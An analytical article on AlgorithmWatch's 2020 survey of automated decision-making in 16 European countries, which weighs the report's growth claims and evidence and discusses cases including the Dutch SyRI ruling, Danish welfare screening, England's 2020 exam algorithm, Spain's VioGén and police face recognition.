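# AlgorithmWatch's Automating Society Report 2020: automated decision-making in 16 European countries

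## What is the report, and how does it differ from the 2019 edition?

AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) surveys the software that public authorities and companies in 16 European countries use to make, prepare or steer decisions about people. It came out on 28 October 2020 as a free 297-page PDF, with one chapter per country and one on the European Union. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that campaigns for fair and transparent algorithms, published it with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation in Gütersloh that runs policy research. In AlgorithmWatch's press release for the launch, *Vast increase of Automated Decision-Making and AI-Based Systems in Europe* (2020), the publishers said that use of these systems had grown enormously and that the vast majority tended to put people at risk rather than help them.

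The survey covers automated decision-making (ADM) systems, a term that includes much more than artificial intelligence. In Estonia, for example, parents no longer apply for family benefits. The state collects and combines data about each newborn and its parents, then pays the parents if they qualify. A program could do this without machine learning by checking a birth record against a list of conditions, but the procedure belongs in the survey because it determines who gets money. The EU AI Act of 2024 is narrower. Its definition, quoted by Brizuela, Montino and colleagues (2024) in *Adoption of AI, Blockchain and other emerging technologies*, requires a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". This generally excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people.

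The first edition, AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society* (2019), set out its own definition of an ADM system, which consists of a decision-making model, the algorithm that turns the model into code, the data the code uses, and "the entire political and economic environment surrounding its use". The last item is unusual, and it means that a researcher looking at a welfare-fraud detector should ask both whether the data are biased and why the government wanted a detector at all (perhaps budget cuts had left too few caseworkers). The editors avoided "AI" because they found the term vague, and because "intelligence" suggests a will of its own that software does not have. The definition's breadth left its boundary unclear, so contributors spent much of their discussion on whether a given example fitted, and when in doubt they usually included it.

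European law already restricted some automated decision-making (ADM). Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific authorisation by law. The word "solely" matters because many ADM systems only rank or flag people and leave the final decision to an official.

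### The people behind it, and what changed after 2019

Fabio Chiusi managed the project at AlgorithmWatch. He wrote the introduction and, with Kristina Penner, the chapter on the EU. The imprint lists him as an editor alongside Sarah Fischer, Nicolas Kayser-Bril and Matthias Spielkamp. In *Automating Society 2020*, a conference talk given six days after the launch, Chiusi (2020) said the team had more than 40 people, including over 30 researchers and journalists from the countries studied.

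These national authors came from different professions. For the Netherlands, IViR's *Report Automating Society 2020* (2020) names Ronan Fahy and Naomi Appelman, both researchers at IViR, the University of Amsterdam's institute for information law. In Greece, the journalist Nikolas Leontopoulos reported a story and Eleftherios Chelioudakis wrote the analysis, according to Homo Digitalis (2020), the digital-rights group that Chelioudakis co-founded. Chiusi's introduction cites that group's campaigning as a success. Some of the people surveying the field were therefore also active in its disputes, though this does not make the Greek chapter wrong.

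The first edition was smaller. Spielkamp was its only editor, and a grant from the Open Society Foundations partly funded it. AlgorithmWatch and the Bertelsmann Stiftung presented it at the European Parliament on 29 January 2019. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's project on algorithms, reframe[Tech], advertised "more than 60" case studies from 12 countries, compared with the "over 100" in the second edition.

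| | 2019 edition | 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Editorial deadline | 30 November 2018 | 30 September 2020 |
| Publication | 29 January 2019 | 28 October 2020 |
| Countries | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, UK | The same 12, plus Estonia, Greece, Portugal and Switzerland |
| Cases | More than 60 | Over 100 |
| Main focus | Public and private uses | Public sector, with some private uses |
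| Country chapters | Political debate, regulation, oversight, list of systems | Journalistic story, research section with list of systems, comic |

A project page, AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report*, set the shift towards the public sector as the main objective for 2020 and also asked researchers for examples of "opportunities and potentials" where they could find them. The report still covers private uses, such as a system that Polish banks piloted to reward employees for smiling. The comics, by Samuel Daveti, Lorenzo Palloni and Alessio Ravazzani, were meant to reach people who would not read a policy report. The recommendations to lawmakers were also rewritten.

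In 2019 the editors left out applications from outside the EU to highlight the role of European companies. The rule had evidently lapsed by 2020, since Chiusi's introduction features a Finnish tool from the Japanese company Fujitsu that looks for signs of social exclusion in young adults. The second team therefore had a wider range of applications to choose from, which affects any comparison of the two totals.

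In August 2020 AlgorithmWatch and the foundation also published a "preview report" on the systems that governments had introduced against COVID-19. *ADM Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chiusi, 2020) described contact-tracing apps, QR codes used to enforce quarantine, and thermal scanners at the doors of supermarkets and museums. Poland had made compulsory an app that used location data and face recognition to check that people in quarantine were at home. Sweden had no contact-tracing app and planned none, while Slovenia had passed rules for one that people who tested positive would have to use. These cases show the value of a broad definition of an ADM system. The same Bluetooth app can be a voluntary, anonymous warning service in one country and a compulsory tracking device backed by fines in another, and a survey of the technology alone would miss the difference.

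### How the researchers found their cases

The national researchers had no common sampling rule and used their own judgement to choose which systems to include. They worked from press reports, official documents and interviews. Of the 31 items in the Italian chapter's reference list, for example, 22 come from newspapers, magazines and news or trade sites, and six from ministries, the police or the courts.

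For Sweden, the 2020 edition used results from a different kind of search. *Tracking algorithms in the social welfare system* (Kaun, 2020) describes how researchers at Södertörn University carried out a large mapping exercise by sending freedom-of-information requests to public agencies, asking each where it made automated decisions with direct effects on a person. Such requests can uncover routine, working systems that no newspaper has covered, whereas a search that starts with newspapers will mostly find scandals and ministerial announcements. A longer country catalogue therefore doesn't show that one state automates more than another.

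The 2019 editors said that contributors had about five days each and could not do investigative research, file freedom-of-information requests or pursue authorities that refused to answer. The 2020 edition had more time and more people, and used such requests at least in Sweden, but Chiusi still called its coverage "far from exhaustive".

Hand-picked cases were about the best that a non-profit could do across 16 countries, because a proper sample requires a full list of the systems to sample from, and few authorities published one in 2020. Chiusi complains at length that researchers struggled to get any meaningful data, and that the lack of transparency blocks the evidence needed to reach a judgement.

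Hand-picked cases cannot show what proportion of all systems are harmful. When the publishers wrote that the "vast majority" of uses put people at risk, they were describing only the examples they had collected. The plan had asked for positive examples and the authors still found few convincing ones, which gives the broader claim some support. But journalists are unlikely to hear about a fraud filter or benefits calculator that works without trouble, or about a harmful one that nobody has noticed. It is hard to say which of these omissions is larger. Chiusi partly concedes the point, writing that judging the real balance of good and harm would take more transparency about goals and more data about how the systems work.

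### Did deployment "vastly increase"?

The boldest factual claim in the introduction is that deployment of ADM systems "has vastly increased in just over a year". Even the period is uncertain, since the two editions' editorial deadlines are 22 months apart and the press release refers to two years.

The published totals give little support for the word "vastly". The 2019 edition counted more than 60 cases in 12 countries, or about 5 per country, and the 2020 edition counted over 100 in 16, or about 6.25. That suggests a rise of 25% per country, which is already modest. Both totals are lower bounds, though, and if "more than 60" meant 69, the rise would shrink to about 9%. The four new countries alone could account for half of the 40 or so extra cases if each supplied 5, the earlier average.

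The two totals count the examples that two differently equipped teams chose to write up, so they don't measure growth in automated decision-making. More effort finds more cases, whether or not the number of systems has grown. The first team had days, while the second network, Chiusi wrote, had been at work for a year by August 2020. An entry in the catalogue also doesn't show when a system started. VioGén, the Spanish police tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, is one of the main examples in the 2020 edition, but Spain has used it since 2007. Courts or governments had also stopped several of the best-known systems in the 2020 edition by the time it appeared, and a measure of growth would have to subtract them.

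Chiusi also cites the spread of face recognition, which the 2019 edition hardly mentions, and the pandemic. The pandemic is probably the strongest evidence of real growth, since no COVID-19 app can have existed when the first edition closed in November 2018. But it is evidence of a burst of emergency tools, some of which did not last. Norway and Lithuania had suspended their apps before the preview report came out.

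His third ground is the breadth of ADM systems, which he writes "now affect almost all kinds of human activities". But the 2019 edition had said nearly the same thing, that applications had spread to "almost all aspects of daily life". Chiusi also describes the systems of 2019 as mostly experimental and the exception rather than the norm, whereas the 2019 edition set out to show that such systems were already in use all over the EU. The two editions differ more in tone than in what they document. Deployment very plausibly rose between 2018 and 2020, but these two surveys cannot show how steeply.

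### The European Commission's rival list

The closest thing to an independent check is the European Commission's own database. The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), began collecting examples of AI in public administration around the time of the first *Automating Society* and gathered 686. That work fed into Public Sector Tech Watch, an online observatory the Commission opened in 2023. For the observatory's landscape report of November 2024, Brizuela and colleagues analysed 1,617 cases, of which 1,295 involved AI, 270 blockchain and 52 other technologies such as virtual reality. By April 2026 the database held over 1,600 uses of AI, according to Knowledge4Policy's *A new framework to accelerate trustworthy AI adoption in public administrations* (2026).

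That is more than ten times AlgorithmWatch's total, but the two lists use different criteria. The Commission selects by technology, so a blockchain register of university degrees qualifies, while a simple rule-based benefits program may not. AlgorithmWatch selects by the effect on people's lives, however simple or sophisticated the software is. The Commission's list also excludes private companies' own uses, such as the Polish smile detector.

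The Commission's collection is more orderly. *Mapping the use of emerging technologies within the public sector* (Veneziano and Gerli, 2025) draws on interviews with nine people who worked on the observatory or its forerunners. Staff and outside contractors look for cases, administrations can also report their own, and the team sorts each case by a fixed taxonomy. The records show whether a system is in use, is a pilot or has been dropped, which anyone measuring growth would need to know.

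The Joint Research Centre's collection of AI cases is still not a census. Its *Selected AI cases in the public sector* (2021) warns against treating the earlier list as "a complete and systematic inventory", and the interviews show why the newer totals need the same caution. One official recalled that the team at first accepted almost any case it was offered, but later asked for a link or other proof. A contractor said the contract required finding a set number of cases. Some of the increase in the AI count from 686 to 1,295 therefore reflects what the Commission paid people to find, much as AlgorithmWatch's total reflects the size of its network.

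The two lists probably also err in opposite directions, because the observatory exists to encourage adoption and AlgorithmWatch exists to catch abuses. The observatory publishes success stories and gives awards, and its staff rate the public value of many cases by their expected benefits, since few have had a formal impact assessment. Both lists are useful for learning how European governments automate decisions, but neither is a reliable source of percentages.

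Veneziano and Gerli also make one direct criticism of AlgorithmWatch in a footnote, saying that it publishes reports with cases but lacks "a proper repository". This is mild compared with what the 2019 editors admitted about their own five-day research, and AlgorithmWatch thought in 2020 that governments should keep such lists themselves, in public registers. But without a repository, AlgorithmWatch's figure of "over 100" cases is hard to check. A reader has to go through 297 pages and decide each time what counts as a case, whereas anyone can download the Commission's cases as a spreadsheet and recount them.

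## What did it find in welfare, child protection and education?

The individual cases are better evidence than the totals. Most of the welfare cases are about detecting fraud or risk. A Dutch case has the fullest public record among them because it ended in court.

### SyRI and the Hague ruling

SyRI (*systeem risico indicatie*, "system risk indication") linked government records on the residents of a chosen neighbourhood and picked out people for fraud investigation. At least two public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax office, had to request an analysis from the Ministry of Social Affairs. The analysis could use 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, housing, education, debts and benefits. In 2014 the Council of State, an official adviser on legislation, found that there was "hardly any personal data that cannot be processed" (quoted in Vervloesem, 2020, *How Dutch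 activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*).

A data-processing agency replaced names with codes, linked the files and compared them with a risk model. Each indicator was worth points, with rarer ones worth more, and people whose total was below a fixed cut-off were dropped. Government analysts reviewed the remaining cases, removed those they thought were false alarms, and sent the rest to the requesting bodies as "risk reports". One possible indicator was low water use, which might mean that a claimant was living with someone at another address or, as Vervloesem points out, that the water meter was broken. A risk report did not prove fraud, and the requesting body still had to investigate. But the report could stay in a register for two years without the person knowing.

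SyRI achieved very little. Vervloesem writes that five municipalities asked for analyses in its first five years, but that only two of the projects ran and neither found any new fraud, according to the newspaper *De Volkskrant*. The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), lists five projects since 2015, two of them in Rotterdam, so five is probably the number of requests, not municipalities.

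A coalition of civil-rights groups and two private citizens sued the state in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, wrote to the court that SyRI was "the digital equivalent of fraud inspectors knocking on every door" in poor areas while leaving richer ones alone. The state confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts".

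On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with that right for a legitimate aim, but it must fairly balance the aim against the intrusion. The judges agreed with the state that fighting fraud was a pressing need, and they rejected the claim that SyRI's poor results made it unnecessary. They also assumed, on the government's word, that SyRI did not currently use deep learning or data mining.

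The state lost mainly because it kept the risk model secret, even from the court, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It described the model as a simple decision tree, but the judges said they could not check this. Without knowing the indicators, people could hardly contest a risk report. It was also impossible to tell whether the model flagged people for being poor or having an immigrant background, a real danger in a system used only in poor districts. The human check for false alarms didn't solve the problem, because the final selection was secret too. The court also objected that each agency judged only whether its own data were necessary, and that no independent body reviewed the combined data use beforehand.

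Chiusi calls this a landmark case, and it was one of the first in which a court used Article 8 to stop a welfare system of this kind. The judges found the law inadequate without insight into the model, "or at least without further legal safeguards to compensate", so a confidential model under strong independent supervision might still be lawful. They did not decide whether SyRI broke Article 22 of the GDPR, although they held that a risk report significantly affects a person even if no penalty follows.

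In April 2020 the government introduced a new data-sharing bill, which critics immediately nicknamed "Super SyRI". Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, called it "arguably more invasive" than the old law. Appelman and Ó Fathaigh also wrote the report's Dutch chapter. The act took effect on 1 March 2025. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), it covers four existing partnerships that deal with organised crime, money laundering, criminal or untaxed assets, and complex cases such as domestic violence. Welfare fraud is not among them, so the nickname fits the amount of data sharing better than its purpose. The trade magazine Computable reports that people will be notified when the partners exchange their data, which never happened under SyRI. FNV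 and the national clients' council, both on the winning side in 2020, still opposed the act.

The article on SyRI remained in the statute after the ruling. The Dutch data protection authority (DPA), Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has reviewed a draft law that would delete it. The draft would also let welfare agencies use people's personal data to offer them services proactively, unless those people opt out.

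### Gladsaxe: scoring families

The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe, outside Copenhagen, and two others tried to find vulnerable children early by giving families points. *Denmark* (Alfter, 2020) lists some of the point values, which are enough to calculate scores for two imaginary families.

| Indicator | Points | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's mental illness | 3,000 | 3,000 | – |
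| Missed doctor's appointment | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unemployment | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Missed dentist's appointment | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| **Total** | | **4,800** | **1,800** |

These totals are simple addition, for illustration only. The model worked with combinations of indicators, and Alfter gives neither the exact rule for combining them nor the score at which a social worker would have stepped in. A parent's mental illness carried more weight than the other three indicators combined, so a family in treatment and coping well could score higher than one with several visible problems. Parents who knew this might have been slower to seek help.

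Academics and journalists criticised the project, and the authorities refused permission to roll it out. In late 2018 Gladsaxe said it had kept working on the algorithm and had added statistical data on children who already received special support. The Danish DPA denied permission, and in 2019 the work stopped without further explanation. In 2020 researchers at Aarhus University announced a decision-support tool for detecting vulnerable children, and critics said it followed the same thinking.

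The case is strong evidence of what a municipality was willing to try, but much weaker evidence of harm. The model never went into general use, and Alfter cites no test of whether the children in high-scoring families were the ones who needed help.

### Udbetaling Danmark: what the small numbers mean

Denmark's national benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), put its checks into use on an enormous scale. It has paid out pensions and housing, family and maternity benefits since 2012. *In a quest to optimize welfare management, Denmark built a surveillance behemoth* (Kayser-Bril, 2020) describes how UDK linked its files to tax, employment and business registers, and from 2015 also looked up claimants' relatives and housemates. In one search, staff looked for women who had worked for a relative's company just long enough to qualify for maternity leave. UDK did not disclose how many innocent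 people this method flagged.

Alfter takes the main figures from a 2019 report by Justitia, a Danish think tank. UDK screened 2.7 million "non-unique" beneficiaries and stopped, adjusted or reclaimed payments in 705 cases in 2017 (about 0.03% of those screened) and 1,094 in 2018 (about 0.04%). Justitia questioned whether so few cases could justify surveillance of so many people.

These figures, however, don't show what share of Danish benefits are wrong, since nobody knows how many errors the screening missed. They also don't show how accurate the screening is. The rate would be 0.04% whether the system flagged 1,200 people or 100,000 to find 1,094 errors, though the first result would be excellent and the second a nuisance. The 2.7 million aren't all different people, because "non-unique" means that a person with two benefits can count twice. UDK also checks income and wealth before granting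 a benefit, and an error caught at that stage never leads to a payment that needs correcting.

UDK handed 25 cases to the police in 2017, according to Alfter. Kayser-Bril's police figure for the same year, 91 people, covers both UDK and the municipalities. His estimate of about €70 million in wrong payments uncovered over 2017 and 2018 also covers the municipalities' checks and includes future payments that the checks prevented, so dividing it by UDK's 1,799 corrections would not give the average value of a correction.

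Kayser-Bril also found mistakes by the agency. In 2015 UDK cut housing benefit for 325,000 households after applying a provision from a bill that parliament never passed. It remains unclear whether the automated checks look for underpayments.

A man brought the legal challenge after he discovered that UDK held a lot of information about him although he received no benefits. The Danish DPA ruled that blanket collection of data on claimants' relatives broke the GDPR. UDK at first refused to comply, saying it needed the data to control fraud, but reported in March 2020 that it had deleted the data. The ruling concerned only housing benefit, and Kayser-Bril could not establish whether UDK had changed anything else. In *Coded Injustice*, published in November 2024, Amnesty International argued that the agency's fraud-control algorithms amounted to mass surveillance and risked discriminating against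 people with disabilities, migrants and people on low incomes.

Danish job centres profile each newly unemployed person, using details such as age, origin and work history to estimate the risk of long-term unemployment. The country's data protection authority reopened its review in 2019 after learning that the ministry had not pointed out the tool in about 1,000 pages of background material. It found the plan lawful but advised later checks for discrimination.

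Sweden went further than the Netherlands on openness. The town of Trelleborg fully automates decisions on social benefit applications, and AlgorithmWatch's *Sweden* describes how a journalist went to court and won public access to the source code. The software company then sent the code to another newspaper without checking it, releasing people's names, identity numbers and details of elderly residents' home care. The case for publishing the rules of a benefits program is still as strong, but someone has to separate the rules from the data first.

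### The 2020 exam grades

The pandemic closed schools, so A-level and GCSE students could not sit their exams in summer 2020. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, collected grades and rankings from teachers and adjusted them with a statistical model. Ofqual expected teachers to be too generous and wanted the overall distribution of grades to be similar to earlier years. The model therefore took past results into account (Wills and Chiusi, 2020, *United Kingdom*).

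To simplify, suppose a school's past results implied one A among 20 chemistry students. Only the student whom the teachers ranked first could get it, however good the second student's work was. The real model also adjusted for the year group's earlier attainment, but George Constantinides of Imperial College London told the Science Media Centre that the method was likely to penalise schools that were good at helping weaker students catch up. He also criticised Ofqual's accuracy tests, which ranked the 2019 students by their actual exam marks instead of teachers' rankings and so made the model look more accurate than it was.

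On 13 August nearly 40% of A-level grades in England, Wales and Northern Ireland came out below the teachers' assessments. Some of the teachers' grades were surely too high, so not all of the lower grades were wrong. The better complaint is that the grading marked down bright students at schools with poor records and gave an advantage to private schools with strong records.

Students protested in Parliament Square, and the UK's data protection regulator pointed out that the law restricts solely automated decisions. The government dropped the algorithm on 17 August and used the teachers' grades. The effects spread beyond schools. Wills and Chiusi cite a *Guardian* report that some 20 councils had stopped using algorithms to flag benefit claims as high-risk. North Tyneside council had already found that its system gave no reasons for its warnings and mainly delayed valid claims.

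Boris Johnson, the prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm". In *Is the algorithm working for us?*, Ofqual's former chair, Taylor, argued instead that the algorithm was unbiased and did what it was designed to do, but that the task was unfair. This seems right. Even with better code, keeping the national distribution steady would be fair to students in other years but could still be very unfair to a strong student at a weak school.

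### Are convincing benefits rare?

In the introduction to AlgorithmWatch's report, Chiusi writes that the team found "very few cases that convincingly demonstrated" a positive impact. This describes the evidence well, though the evidence may be even weaker than he meant to suggest, since even his favourable examples are poorly supported.

Calatayud (2020), in *Spain*, looks most closely at VioGén, the Spanish police system for domestic violence. When a woman reports her partner or ex-partner, an officer fills in a standard form, and an algorithm uses the answers to assign one of five risk levels, from none observed to extreme, each with its own protection measures. Officers may raise the level, but Calatayud cites a 2014 study in which they left it unchanged in 95% of cases. The report's introduction credits VioGén with "reasonable performance indexes" and with helping to protect many women.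 Calatayud is much more cautious. He found that official figures mixed first and follow-up assessments, and sometimes counted assessments as if they were separate cases, which made it hard to tell how low scores related to later killings.

The risk protocol had already been revised using a four-year study of factors linked to homicide. reframe[Tech] reported that the new version seemed to have almost doubled the number of high-risk cases. Either the old version underestimated the risk to many women or the new one overestimates it for some, and the totals alone can't show which.

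Later outside reviews were more critical. *The External Audit of the VioGen System*, by the algorithm-auditing company Eticas and the Ana Bella Foundation, which campaigns against gender violence, concluded that the system ranked women's risk too low. The auditors had no access to VioGén's data, so they could not measure its error rate, but their objection to the form does not depend on that data. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* points out that officers must reduce a distressed woman's account to 35 indicators, each marked "present" or "not present".

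*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a *New York Times* article republished by The Star, reports that in a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women, or 56%, had scores of negligible or low risk. Judging the algorithm by this figure also requires the share of all assessed women who had such scores, which the comparison omits. If that share were 90%, the killings would be concentrated among the higher-risk cases and the score would be informative. If it were also 56%, the score would be no better than chance at picking out these victims. The finding is serious for women's protection either way, because officials said that police still accepted the score about 95% of the time. Spanish police were still using VioGén in 2025, when Morondo Taramundi examined its place in Spain's law on gender violence. It may well protect women better than officers'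 unaided judgement did, but nobody has published the comparison that would show it.

Portugal's prescription checks have the most impressive figure, but the evidence for it is weaker. Software verifies that the doctor is registered and the patient exists, and looks for odd patterns, such as one doctor's patients collecting more than 100 packages from the same pharmacy in a day. In *Automated verification of prescriptions helped crackdown on medical fraud*, Simões (2020) reports that fraud fell by 80% in the first year, according to the national health service, which ran the scheme. She gives no baseline or method. Chiusi kept the word "reportedly", while the Bertelsmann Stiftung stated the fall as fact in its announcement.

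Some reduction is plausible, because even a basic check against a register makes it harder to write prescriptions in the names of dead doctors and dead patients, as fraudsters had done in an earlier scandal. But the health service had been analysing invoices for suspicious patterns since 2012, so the improvement after 2016 may owe more to digital prescriptions than to sophisticated detection. In the first half of 2017, the control centre referred €21.1 million of suspicious claims to prosecutors, about 6% of the value it processed. Simões does not report how many led to convictions.

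The case for Estonia's automatic family benefits, introduced in 2019, is the simplest, because the rules are clear and families no longer miss out by not knowing how to apply. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Estonia* (2020), parents must confirm that they have received an e-mailed notice before the money comes, a step the introduction leaves out. However, the chapter relies on the agency's own announcement and cites no evaluation. Comparing how many eligible families went unpaid before and after 2019 would show how much the change helped.

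## What did it find about face recognition, policing and borders?

In the introduction to AlgorithmWatch's report, Chiusi calls face recognition arguably the "newest, quickest, and most concerning development" of the period. It was "nearly absent" from the 2019 edition, but the 2020 team found it in schools, stadiums, airports and casinos as well as in police work. Chiusi warns that if nobody challenges the trend, people will come to accept constant, opaque surveillance as normal.

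The description of face recognition as "newest" is doubtful, because Slovenian police had used it since 2014 and Brussels Airport had installed passport gates with it in 2015. Police pilots in Brussels, Berlin and South Wales all began in 2017. All of this happened before the first edition closed in November 2018, so face recognition is nearly absent from that edition partly because its team missed it, which police secrecy made easy to do. *Slovenian police acquire automated tools first, legalizes them later* (Kučić, 2020) describes how Slovenian activists were surprised to find their country in an AlgorithmWatch survey of police forces. Most of the forces that answered the survey either used face recognition or planned to, according to *At least 11 police forces use face recognition in the EU* (Kayser-Bril).

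The use of face recognition also grew. AlgorithmWatch's *Belgium* (2020) describes two systems that started in 2019. One lets season-ticket holders into a football stadium in Molenbeek, and the other helps police around Kortrijk search video footage by clothing, vehicle type and, if an investigating judge asks for it, by face.

### Checking one face or searching a crowd

The same face recognition software can be used for verification or identification. In verification, it compares a face with one stored picture to check that a person is who they claim to be. The gates at Brussels airport did this with the photograph on the passport chip, but the airport scrapped them in early 2020, after spending €2.4 million, because they kept breaking down. In identification, the software compares a face with everyone on a list, often without the person knowing. The European Commission's White Paper on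 AI of February 2020 treated verification as uncontroversial and called remote identification the most intrusive form of face recognition.

Searching a crowd also produces far more false alarms. Suppose a station camera scans 100,000 people a day, ten of whom are on a watchlist. If the system spots eight of the ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other people, about 100 of its 108 alarms are false. At a passport gate, the same error rate would let through one impostor in 1,000, and few travellers are impostors.

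Some uses fall in between, and a report for the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament puts searches in which people cooperate in a separate category. At the Molenbeek stadium, for example, cameras search for season-ticket holders among the arriving fans, but the database contains only fans who agreed and uploaded a picture.

### Why consent was not enough

Agreement of this kind is not always valid. In autumn 2018 a Swedish school used face recognition for a few weeks to register attendance in one class. The pupils had consented, and explicit consent is one of the grounds for using biometric data under the GDPR. The Swedish DPA nevertheless fined the municipality 200,000 kronor (about €19,000) in 2019, the country's first fine under the GDPR. Consent must be freely given, and the DPA found the imbalance of power between a school and its pupils too great for that. The school should also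 have assessed the risks properly and consulted the DPA beforehand.

Two French high schools planned face recognition gates with the American company Cisco, and the national regulator, CNIL, objected in October 2019. The report's introduction says CNIL ruled the project illegal, while the EU chapter correctly calls the objection a non-binding opinion and says a lawsuit was still under way. But in February 2020, months before the report's editorial deadline, an administrative court in Marseille had already annulled the regional council's decision to run the trial.

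Consent is even weaker in public spaces. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the EU's data protection supervisor, pointed out that people who need to use a public space "cannot opt out, still less opt in". Portugal's data protection authority refused to approve police video surveillance in the towns of Leiria and Portimão because it thought this would amount to "large-scale systematic monitoring and tracking of people". Its objection went well beyond ordinary cameras and covered identifying people by their physical characteristics.

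The Polish bank PKO BP raised the problem of consent at work when it piloted Quantum CX, a system that counts smiles, in several branches. According to *Poland* (Mileszyk and Tarkowski, 2020), employees could exchange their smiles for prizes, and the bank gave money to charity for customers' smiles. Taking part was voluntary, and employees could choose to let their manager see only the branch total. The bank's president, Jagiełło (2019), told Poland's Ombudsperson in a letter that the system was a pilot. The Ombudsperson doubted that it complied with labour law and the GDPR, and asked the Chief Labour Inspector to investigate. The city of Sopot still started its own pilot.

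A program can count smiles without knowing whose they are, so smile detection is not strictly face recognition, but the bank had to link smiles to employees to hand out prizes. An employee who hides her score from her manager may look suspicious, so the privacy setting only partly addresses the Swedish regulator's objection about pupils.

### Police use before the rules

The Belgian police tried live face recognition at Brussels Airport in early 2017. Four cameras took snapshots of passengers, and software compared them with a blacklist of suspects. The system raised so many false alarms that the police stopped the test in March. The oversight body for police information learned of the pilot only in July 2019, when the head of the federal police told a magazine that he wanted face recognition at the airport. When the oversight body visited, it found the system still "partially active", taking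 snapshots of every passenger but no longer comparing them with the blacklist. The police had stored data on about 100,000 faces for a time, and had neither assessed the privacy risks nor told the oversight body about the pilot.

The oversight body then demanded a temporary ban. Chiusi's introduction reverses the order of events by saying the system was still partially active despite the ban, which makes the police look openly defiant. The report's Belgian chapter supports a less serious accusation, that the police left a failed experiment running for two years without telling anyone.

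Slovenia is a clearer case of police using face recognition before they had legal authority for it. Kučić reports that the police developed a program called Face Trace and used it to compare images such as police sketches with a database of photographs, which covered about 30,000 people in 2014. Some Slovenians suspected that the database also included pictures from Facebook and from protests, which the police never clearly confirmed or ruled out. The Information Commissioner repeatedly criticised the use of biometrics from 2015, but the government ignored the warnings. Kučić says the practice was legalised five years after it began, but the amendments he describes date from 2017, three years after it began.

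The same 2017 reform allowed automatic number-plate recognition. The Human Rights Ombudsman challenged the number-plate rules in the Constitutional Court but left out biometrics, explaining later that there had been no public controversy about them. The court annulled the number-plate rules, as IOI's *Constitutional Court bans automatic licence plate recognition* records. The rules on faces, which the court never considered, stayed in force, and in April 2020 an emergency COVID-19 law gave the police further powers to use face recognition when identifying people.

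Germany's federal police tested face recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018, and the trial produced many false positives and false negatives. Interior minister Horst Seehofer still drafted a bill to authorise the technology nationwide, but withdrew it in early 2020 after criticism from several parties. AlgorithmWatch credits activists with the withdrawal. Their campaign surely mattered, but the trial's poor results must have made it much easier to win.

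### Bridges against South Wales Police

The most important court case came from Wales. Gordon's *Automated facial recognition in law enforcement* calls it the first in the world to examine the legal questions that face recognition raises. Ed Bridges, from Cardiff, said that South Wales Police had scanned his face without his consent while he was Christmas shopping in December 2017, and again at a peaceful protest against an arms fair in March 2018. The police compared passing faces with a watchlist, which did not include Bridges, and almost immediately deleted the data of people who did not match.

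The High Court, sitting in Cardiff, ruled on 4 September 2019 that the police had acted lawfully. Bridges appealed with the help of Liberty, a civil-rights group, and on 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal found for him on three of five grounds:

- The legal framework had "fundamental deficiencies", because it left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras.
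- The police had not carried out an adequate data protection impact assessment.
- They had not met their duty as a public authority to consider whether the software might discriminate.

Bridges lost on the other two grounds, one about a missing policy document and one about proportionality. AlgorithmWatch wrongly reports that the court found the use of face recognition disproportionate. The judges accepted that the likely benefits outweighed the very small effect on Bridges, and they refused to multiply that effect by the number of other people scanned.

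The mistake matters because the police could fix all three defects with clearer rules, a proper impact assessment and a test for bias. A finding that scanning crowds was disproportionate would have been much harder to overcome. South Wales Police later resumed using live face recognition.

The court made no finding on whether the software, called NeoFace, was biased, because it had no evidence on which to decide. The police said they did not have access to the demographic make-up of the data used to train the program. The judges replied that the force had "never sought to satisfy themselves", directly or through an independent check, that the program had no unacceptable bias by race or sex. A police force therefore can't use a supplier's secrecy as an excuse for not testing. The Hague court had told the Dutch government something similar about SyRI six months earlier.

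### Face databases and crime forecasts

Dutch police search for faces mainly after a crime. Ó Fathaigh and Appelman (2020), in *Netherlands*, describe the system they use, called Catch. A *VICE* investigation in July 2019 found that it contained over 2.2 million images of 1.3 million people whom the police may suspect of a serious offence. Officers can send it pictures from a smartphone app. In 2017 it identified 93 suspects. Whether that is a good result depends on how many searches the police ran and how many of the 93 they would have found anyway. The size of the database also matters, because a suspect need not have been convicted.

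The Dutch police also forecast where crime will happen. Their Crime Anticipation System, used in various versions since 2014, divides a city into squares of 125 by 125 metres. Every two weeks it uses past police reports and conviction records to highlight the squares with the highest risk of certain violent crimes, and the police send more patrols there.

Such forecasts can reinforce themselves. If extra patrols record more offences in a square, the next forecast will rate its risk higher, even if crime there is no worse than elsewhere. The danger is greatest for offences that police mainly discover while on patrol, such as street drug dealing, and smaller for burglary, which victims usually report.

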